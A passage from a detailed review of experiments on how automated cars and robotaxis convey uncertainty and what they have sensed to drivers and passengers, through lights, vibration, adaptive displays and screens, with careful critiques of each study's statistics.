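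Designers have tried showing some of the information at the edge of the driver's vision, conveying it through touch, and displaying it only when the driver seems to need it.

### Ambient light with a line of text

Peripheral vision is poor for reading but good for detecting changes in colour and brightness. In *Designing transparency for automated driving* (2025), Jingyu Huang, Yinglin Wu and Tingru Zhang used ambient light to show a simulated car's level of uncertainty. The light was green in normal conditions, yellow in fog or where lane markings were faded, and red when conditions got worse. In dense fog, the light turned red before a takeover alert, which sounded only 33 metres (3 seconds) from a stopped vehicle.

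The 54 participants, mostly students with about two years' driving experience, formed six groups. The light was constant, blinking or breathing (slowly brightening and dimming). Half the participants also saw a short text when the light turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". The light conveyed SAT 3 information and the text SAT 2. A number-search task divided participants' attention.

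| Measure | Moving light, compared with constant | Text, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | No difference | Faster |
| Smallest time to collision | No difference | Longer (safer) |
| Sideways movement in the lane | No difference | More |
| Hardest braking | No difference | No difference |
| Share of gaze on the road, red light | No difference | No difference |
| Skin conductance | Higher level with breathing | Stronger responses |
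| Workload rating | Higher with breathing and blinking | No difference |
| Trust rating | No difference | No difference |
| Acceptance and perceived usefulness | No difference | Lower |

The text probably helped because it appeared before the alert. Some drivers who saw it took over early, without waiting for the alert, and three seconds would have left little time to read it. In the Tongji experiment, by contrast, adding reasons to projections had no measurable effect, but the drivers never needed to act.

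Huang, Wu and Zhang interpret the extra sideways movement as less stable driving. However, the drivers had to get around a stopped vehicle, and a driver who moves fully into the next lane shows more sideways movement than one who only just clears the obstacle. The longer time to collision suggests that the drivers with text had more room.

For safety, Huang, Wu and Zhang recommend a breathing light with text. Their case for the text is reasonable, but their case for breathing relies on skin conductance, a measure of arousal that they treat as a sign of risk perception. The arousal could equally reflect stress, since the breathing light also raised workload and did not improve any measure of takeover performance. The red breathing light pulsed once a second, while the blinking light came on once every three seconds, so the frequency of the change may matter more than its pattern. On these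 results, a constant light with text looks better, although drivers liked the system less with the text.

The tests again count some people more than once. The published statistics imply 84 takeovers and 102 sets of ratings from at most 54 people. In the worst case, where each person's two records were identical, the workload result would still be significant (p ≈ .03), but the faster takeovers and lower usefulness ratings would be borderline (both p ≈ .06).

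A bigger limitation is that every group had a light. The equal gaze figures might mean that a constant light already drew as much attention to the road as any light could, as Huang, Wu and Zhang suggest, or that none of the lights affected gaze. The experiment also could not show whether light is easier on drivers than a screen. Krüger and colleagues report that Kunze and co-workers made that comparison in 2019. A peripheral light, with vibration added at the highest level of uncertainty, led to lower workload, better-distributed attention and better takeovers than a display that drivers had to look at directly. The vibration may account for part of the gain.

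Moving uncertainty out of the driver's central vision does not guarantee the driver will look up. Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), a research summary from a company that makes driver-monitoring systems, concludes that an uncertainty display alone may reduce attention to driving when the driver is also doing an everyday non-driving task. Interrupting the video participants were watching made them alternate between it and the road, but did not significantly affect how much of it they remembered. Combining interruptions with the uncertainty display looked most promising.

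### Vibration that conveys what the car senses

A light can show that something is wrong but usually not where. Vibration can show both, and a driver looking at a phone can still feel it. In the truck scene, the front of a belt or seat could vibrate more strongly as the car approached the truck. Vibration could not easily convey why the car was changing lanes, so it is better for communicating detections and uncertainty than the reasons for the car's actions.

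*Displaying System Situation Awareness Increases Driver Trust in Automated Driving* (Sonoda and Wada, 2017) used a vibrating display to tell drivers what the automated system had sensed around the car. As the title states, the main finding was that this increased trust. As with the Tongji display, higher trust alone does not show that drivers' trust was better calibrated.

Krüger and colleagues tested what happens when the sensing gets worse, though their 14 participants were driving manually. Each wore a belt with 16 small motors. Vibration on one side of the waist showed the direction of a vehicle on a collision course. It began when a collision was 9 seconds away and grew steadily stronger as the collision got closer. When the system could detect that a vehicle was ahead or behind but not which lane it was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions once a second.

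Participants drove at about 120 km/h in fog that limited visibility to 33 metres. The table covers slower vehicles ahead that they had to avoid. The warning times assume these vehicles travelled at 80 km/h, as the experiment specified.

| Belt signal | First warning before a collision | Average smallest time to contact |
|---|---|---|
| Exact direction at any distance | 9 s | 3.92 s |
| Vague direction beyond 33 m | 9 s | 2.59 s |
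| Nothing beyond 33 m | About 3 s | 1.24 s |

The vague signal also lowered workload compared with no signal beyond 33 metres, and drivers looked in their mirrors more when a vehicle approached from behind. They rated the vague signal about as useful as the exact one. In rain that degraded the sensors but left the drivers' view clear, the vague signal made no significant difference to workload.

The experiment shows the value of an early warning more clearly than that of showing uncertainty, because drivers with the vague signal had about 6 seconds' more notice than those with no signal beyond 33 metres. A test of the effect of showing uncertainty would compare the vague signal with an equally early one that indicated a single lane and was sometimes wrong.

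In a later test of automated driving, *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compared visual, audible (spoken or otherwise) and vibrating signals of the car's confidence with no signal, using 34 people in virtual reality. Sound and vibration improved trust, perceived safety and user experience. People also did less of their non-driving task in critical situations when the car communicated its confidence. This change in behaviour is better evidence of calibrated trust than the higher trust ratings, because it occurred when the automation was having difficulty.

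### How an adaptive display chooses what to show

Light and touch carry less information than a screen. Designers could also keep the screen but vary how much it shows according to the driver's state. It might show more detail to a driver who trusts the car too much and less to one who is overloaded.

The clearest demonstration comes from a building-search task rather than driving. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people in an online experiment searched buildings with advice from a simulated robot that was right 70% of the time. Before each search, the robot recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but meeting a gunman in light armour added another 20 seconds. The display showed the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a bar showing the danger the robot's sensors detected,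 or both of these with seven thermal images.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden. Here the hidden state is whether the person's trust and workload are each high or low. The loop has five steps:

1. **Observe.** The program records whether the person followed the last recommendation and how long they took to decide.
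2. **Estimate.** It updates the probabilities of high trust and high workload. The model gives a newcomer an 87% chance of high trust. People with high trust reject advice about 2% of the time, and those with low trust nearly always do. One rejection therefore cuts the estimate to about 13%. Similarly, a decision in under about 1.2 seconds points to low workload.
3. **Predict.** For each possible display, the program calculates how trust and workload are likely to change, given the new recommendation and whether the last one was right. Akash and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 196 people who had used all three displays.
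4. **Choose.** It picks the display with the best expected result over this search and later ones, weighing correct decisions against speed.
5. **Show and repeat.** The person's response to the new display becomes the next observation.

The weighting in the fourth step greatly changes what the display shows. With equal weights, the controller never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. When correct decisions counted about ten times as much as speed, it showed the images to people who very probably trusted the robot. This was meant to lower excessive trust, since the images helped people spot bad advice.

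Akash and colleagues tested the controller on 197 other people. Decision quality and speed both fell between those for the fixed displays with the least and most information. With the ten-to-one weighting, people made better decisions than with the fixed middle display but took longer. The controller therefore lets a designer tune the trade-off between decision quality and speed. The results are weaker evidence that adapting the display is better than choosing one good fixed display, because a fixed middle display is also a compromise.

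### From searching buildings to driving

Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, adapted the loop to a simulated car that drove through city intersections. The display could show or hide boxes around cars and pedestrians. The program estimated trust from takeovers and workload from gaze, instead of using answers to recommendations. Sixteen people took part, and ten provided usable eye-tracking data for the model. In the model, the boxes generally kept trust higher but also raised workload.

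The estimates of trust and workload are both crude. Low trust always meant that the driver had taken over, and high trust nearly always meant that the driver had not, so the trust estimate measured little more than reliance. The model also associated looking at pedestrians and pavements with high workload, although a driver who is supervising the car well would look at them at a busy crossing.

The way the controller was scored is also a problem. The controller earned a point for high trust in a reliable car or low trust in an unreliable one, and lost a point for the reverse. Because the boxes kept trust high even when the car was unreliable, this scoring favors hiding them when the car is driving badly, which is when a supervisor most needs them. The controller also requires an accurate measure of the car's reliability, which the car does not have during a silent failure.

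*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) uses a more sophisticated method than earlier work to estimate a driver's state. The researchers put 20 people in a simulated SAE Level 3 car and analysed data from 15, estimating trust, workload and perceived risk with a separate model for each driver. Their program checked every second whether the automation was on, and drivers occasionally rated all three states at intersections. The program then calculated a range in which the driver's state should lie, without assuming that errors followed a particular statistical distribution.

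For 11 drivers, the range agreed with at least 75% of their later ratings. However, some of these ranges were wide, which makes agreement easier. For two of the four drivers with perfect agreement, the ranges covered over a third of all possible values.

The predictions of reliance were more useful. Given one moment when a driver had the automation on and one when it was off, the program correctly distinguished them 60 seconds in advance about 82% of the time, compared with 68% for a model that received no updates during the test. Each update took less than a tenth of a second, fast enough for use in a car.

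The program still depends on drivers stopping to rate themselves, and the simulated car never made a mistake. Jeevanandam and Jain varied the difficulty of the road but not the display, so their model cannot predict the effect of showing more or less information. They leave connecting the model to an adaptive system for future work. Their review cites earlier closed-loop systems that improved performance or safety, including one for managing drivers' trust, so the general idea has some support in driving. A patent, *System and method for providing adaptive trust calibration in driving automation*, describes a loop that uses gaze and reliance to set the car's transparency, but it is not evidence that the loop helps drivers.

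### When the display changes by itself

A missing box tells the driver that the car has not detected a road user only if the display always marks the road users it detects. If the display also removes boxes when the driver seems overloaded, the car may have detected a road user whose box is missing. Krüger and colleagues raise the same objection to a belt that does not vibrate when the driver already seems aware of a hazard, because the driver could not tell whether the system had detected it.

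There is some evidence that people can cope with changing displays. Participants in the building search performed roughly as expected from the trade-off, even though the display sometimes changed quickly from one search to the next. But they had practised with all three versions, and every version included a recommendation, so they never had to work out what a missing one meant. Akash and colleagues also acknowledge that their model was based on data from people using fixed displays and does not account for the effect of the changes. They suggest retraining it on data from changing displays, which could capture confusion that affects people's decisions or response times.

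A simpler remedy is to change the display in response to what happens on the road instead of the driver's estimated state. Huang's text appeared whenever the traffic light turned red, a rule that a driver can learn and check. A car could also show its planned path and detection boxes at all times and adapt only the explanations. The driver would then lose some detail when the workload estimate was wrong, but a missing box would still mean that the car had not detected the object.

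## Passengers in driverless vehicles

Passengers in a driverless taxi have no brake pedal, so unlike drivers, they can't brake when the display shows no box around a cyclist. A display therefore can't make them better safeguards. It can only change how the ride feels and whether they book another. Passengers rely on the vehicle mainly by choosing to ride in it, so well-calibrated trust would mean using services that drive safely and avoiding those that don't.

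Few experiments study passengers who can't take over the driving. Even in the Tongji SAE Level 4 experiment, participants could take over by pressing a button. Passengers also want things that the SAT model doesn't cover. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes an earlier usability test with nine people. They expected the screen to show the trip and the car's status, which is SAT 1 information, and to offer an easy way out in an emergency.

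### Two rides in a commercial robotaxi

*Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort* (Xie, Wang and He, 2025) reports a test of a display in a driverless taxi service operating in Guangzhou, China. The 16 participants, aged 18 to 32, had never ridden in a driverless car. Each took two 15 km rides of about half an hour through weekday traffic, at least three days apart. A headrest screen showed the car's planned path, updated as traffic changed, and the road users, traffic lights and lane markings the car had detected. The experimenters covered this part of the screen on the first ride for half the participants and on the second ride for the rest.

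The display gave SAT 1 information and, because it showed the planned path, a little SAT 3 information, but it gave no reasons for the vehicle's actions. The cover hid both the detected objects and the path, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

The display made no significant difference to trust (p = .3) or to how transparent the car seemed (p = .6). Riding in the car significantly raised trust, by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale during the first ride. Trust was still 0.38 points above its starting level before the second ride and 0.59 points above it afterwards, a gain of about 0.2 points that was not significant. The paper reports F = .08 with p = .04 for the difference between the two rides, which is impossible. The averages fit the p-value, so the F is probably a misprint.

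Each person took only two rides, so the experiment can't show what happens to trust after ten or fifty. In a J.D. Power survey reported by FI Magazine, 47% of robotaxi users said they had gained trust and 2% said they had lost it. This also suggests that riding raises trust, but these users had chosen to ride.

Riders' ratings of transparency rose by 1.46 points between the start and end of a ride, with or without the display. The ratings came from two questions, on whether the car behaved consistently and whether the rider could predict what it would do. Riders apparently learned how the car behaved by feeling it brake and turn for half an hour, without help from a screen.

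Participants also had little reason to look at the path display, which was at the edge of a screen playing documentaries. Their pay depended partly on how well they answered questions about the films, and an experimenter in the next seat reminded them to watch the films. This setup is a reasonable imitation of a passenger absorbed in a film, but it is a poor test of how the display affects someone who looks at it.

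### What 16 people can reveal

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could reliably detect only large effects. With 16 people each tested twice, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between each person's two scores of about 0.75 times the standard deviation of those differences.

If the reported p-value of .04 is right, the published results imply a standard error of roughly 0.15 points on the trust scale for the difference in trust gained between two rides. The comparison between rides with and without the display should be about as precise, because the experimenters balanced their order. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the display would have had to add about 0.45 points to the trust gained on a ride, or four-fifths of the gain from the first ride.

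The observed difference works out at about 0.15 points, but the published statistic doesn't indicate which condition scored higher. If the display condition did, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of nearly 0.5. The display could have had no effect on trust, or raised it almost as much as a first ride did. Xie and colleagues conclude that showing the path "may be considered optional" for trust and transparency, but a study of 16 people is too small to establish that.

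Motion sickness matters to passengers who watch films in a moving car. Xie and colleagues tested a display of the car's planned path with people prone to motion sickness. Overall symptom scores rose by a median of 6.9 points without the display and 2.1 with it, but the difference was not significant (p = .4), and sickness ratings taken every minute also showed no effect. The path shows turns but not braking, so a display that also showed acceleration might help more.

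### Other displays, moving and parked

Other researchers have reported clearer benefits. Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of system transparency on trust*, gave 25 people rides in a low-speed automated pod in an indoor arena. The riders tried four interfaces, from a simple journey tracker to an augmented-reality windscreen. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, used real cars on the road and added graphics through mixed reality. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, put 36 people in an automated shuttle in real traffic for about eight minutes. Half of them saw a visualisation of what the shuttle was doing.

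In *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user* (2021), Ma, Morris and colleagues sat 30 people in a parked Nissan at Loughborough University and showed them ten dashcam videos of about two minutes each. One group saw nothing on a tablet behind the steering wheel, a second saw road signs and what the car had detected, and a third saw all of this plus what the car would do next.

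| Setting | What the display showed | Closest SAT level | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi in traffic | Detected objects and planned path | SAT 1 | Not significant |
| Pod in an arena | Hazards and planned path | SAT 1, or SAT 2 where a hazard explains a manoeuvre | Higher than before the trial |
| Car on the road | What the car perceived | SAT 1 | Higher |
| Shuttle in traffic | What the shuttle was doing | SAT 1 | Not significant |
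| Parked car with videos | Road signs and detections | SAT 1, though a sign can also be a reason | Not significant |
| Parked car with videos | The same, plus the next action | SAT 1 | Higher |

Nearly everything in the table is SAT 1 information, so these experiments show little about whether passengers benefit from reasons or predictions. Even within SAT 1, their results differ.

Oliveira and colleagues found that trust in the pod with the augmented-reality windscreen, or with an animated picture of the surroundings, was significantly higher after the trial than before it. A pod with a blank screen might have produced the same gain, since trust also rose during the first ride in Guangzhou, where the display made no measurable difference. The pod riders clearly preferred the two richer interfaces, though some questioned whether they wanted the information all the time, and some felt motion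 sick with the more engaging content.

Kim's experiment is the main evidence that displays can help passengers on real roads. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and awareness without adding mental effort, even when the display did not explain the underlying causes. The experiment also suggests showing the explanation only when traffic becomes risky, to limit clutter for passengers who feel overwhelmed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites other work in real vehicles, where showing detections and the planned path made the display more useful and the ride more pleasant.

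In the shuttle, passengers with the visualisation reported more enjoyment, greater ease of use and a stronger sense of control. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the visualisation improved understanding of the shuttle's actions, but they found no significant difference in transparency ratings, trust or perceived safety. With 18 people per group, they too could reliably detect only large effects. The visualisation made passengers feel more in control but gave them no additional control. That feeling may be worth having as a comfort, but it is not evidence of how safely the shuttle drove.

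### Ten videos are not ten people

The largest apparent effect comes from the parked Nissan. Trust scores averaged 91 out of 140 with no display, 92 when the display showed signs and detections, and 105 when it also showed the next action. Ma and colleagues report p < .001 for the fullest display's advantage over each of the other conditions.

In those tests, Ma and colleagues treated each video, rather than each person, as a data point. For each video, they added up the scores of the ten people in each group, then compared one group's ten totals with another's. Recalculating the tests from the published totals gives exactly the reported statistics. But the same ten people produced all ten of a group's totals, so this is pseudoreplication, as in the Tongji console experiment.

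With ten people per group, a gap of 13 points would be significant only if individuals' average scores had a standard deviation below about 14 points, or 0.7 points per question. People usually differ by more than that on seven-point scales like these. The questionnaire may also have widened the gap, because four of its 20 questions were about the feedback, and people without a display had less feedback to rate highly.

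Trust also rose in the group without a display, by about 10 points between the first video and the last. All the groups saw the videos in the same order, so the roads they showed may explain part of that rise. Still, the rise is nearly as large as the gap attributed to the display.

### When the car does something unexpected

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, compared the effect of information with that of events on the road. Using still images and a short narration, they asked 206 licensed drivers online to imagine themselves in an automated car. Half saw only navigation and speed, while the others saw all the data the car was processing and its recommended action, which together cover SAT 1 and much of SAT 2.

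Each participant went through two scenarios. On a motorway, another car cut in dangerously and the automated car braked hard. On an empty suburban street, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason before a school came into view from behind trees. After each one, participants rated their comfort and trust and chose what they would do, from continuing to use their phone to taking the wheel. Tanevska and colleagues converted these choices into SAE Levels 0 to 3 to measure how much autonomy people would grant the car.

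More information raised trust and comfort slightly. Where the difference was significant, a randomly chosen person with the fuller interface had a 55 to 64% chance of giving a higher rating than someone with the less detailed one. A 50% chance would mean no effect. The largest difference was in comfort when the car slowed for the school, which people could not see, unlike the Tongji truck.

Information had almost no effect on the autonomy people would grant. The one significant difference, again in the scene with the hidden school, would not remain significant after a strict correction for the roughly two dozen comparisons. The scenario mattered far more. Someone who saw the suburb had a 68 to 82% chance of granting more autonomy than someone who saw the motorway at the same point in the study. Trust was similar in both places at first, then fell on the motorway once the other car cut in.

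A robotaxi passenger can't choose between holding the wheel and checking a phone. The nearest equivalent is choosing whether to take the taxi on a motorway, and these results suggest that the route would influence that choice more than the screen would. However, the motorway scenario combined higher speed with a near-collision, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the road from that of the near-collision.

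Detailed information can also make passengers uncomfortable. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. The car always drove correctly and explained its actions aloud. On one ride the explanations were vague, calling every traffic light a "traffic sign" and every cyclist a "vehicle". On the other two they were specific. One in 22 explanations revealed that the car had misidentified something on one of these rides, and half did on the other.

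| Average rating (1 to 7) | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious when half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. Vague explanations were as reassuring as specific ones that were nearly all correct, and would have remained so however poorly the car detected its surroundings. An operator concerned only with passengers' comfort would therefore have good reason to use vague explanations.

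Whether that would harm passengers depends on what the errors indicate about the car's driving. Here they had no effect on the driving, so the anxiety did not benefit passengers. In a real car, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist half the time would be a good reason to take a different taxi, but a passenger who hears only about "road users" can't know about the mistakes.

### Why simulators and moving vehicles may disagree

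In *Portobello*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment in a laboratory simulator and in a real car on Roosevelt Island in New York. Thirty-two people sat in the passenger seat, and in the real car a headset added virtual pedestrians to the street. At crosswalks, the car sometimes prompted them through a phone to indicate whether it was safe to proceed.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Laboratory | Road |
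|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| Safety | 4.58 | 4.16 |
| Car's performance | 3.42 | 4.35 |

The data favoured no difference in trust or anxiety between the laboratory and the real car by about three to one. People felt safer in the laboratory, as expected, since there was no risk of a collision. The similar trust ratings are only mildly reassuring, because participants knew that a researcher was driving the real car, and one said they had forgotten to imagine it was driverless.

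Driving simulators in general have a mixed record. Bu and colleagues cite a review that found that, among more than 21,000 publications on driving simulation, only 44 compared a simulator with real driving. Only half of the simulators proved valid, and some of those were valid for one measure but not another.

Whether the car was moving could explain part of the disagreement over displays. Passengers in a moving car feel it slow and lean, so a screen adds less than it does in a parked car, where it is the only advance notice of a turn. This fits the contrast between the Nissan and the robotaxi, but not Kim's results from real roads. Differences in attention may fit all three results better. Ma's participants were told to watch the display and Xie's to watch a film, while Kim's display appeared over the passengers' view.

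Real risk could make a nervous passenger value evidence that the car has seen the lorry alongside, but the passenger may also take a wrong label more seriously than someone in a headset would. People who answer online surveys may never have felt that nervousness or overcome it. *Human factors user requirements and user acceptance of ride sharing*, a paper on shared automated vehicles, suggests this as one reason why online surveys and real-world trials give partly contradictory pictures of acceptance.

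Exposure matters because most experiments measure trust when it is changing fastest. Any increase in trust over a first ride combines the effects of the display and the ride itself, and only a comparison with people who rode without the display can separate them.

Passengers also judge a car by how it drives. Tanevska and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment in which aggressive driving lowered passengers' trust and defensive, predictable driving raised it. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, which draws on 18 interviews and 22 rides in commercial robotaxis, some riders likewise saw cautious driving as safer. Xie's robotaxi drove cautiously and every ride was smooth, which left little for a display to explain. A display might help passengers more in a car that brakes late, although smoother braking would probably help them even more.

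Preferences about wording and timing may carry over between settings more easily than trust ratings do. *Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles* tested an interface with 66 people online and 12 in the field, and both groups preferred brief messages suited to the situation. It is less clear whether the benefit of a display carries over. Bu and colleagues used one interface in both settings, so they could compare the settings but not the advantage of one display over another. Comparing that advantage across settings would require testing the same two displays on the same people in the laboratory and on the road.
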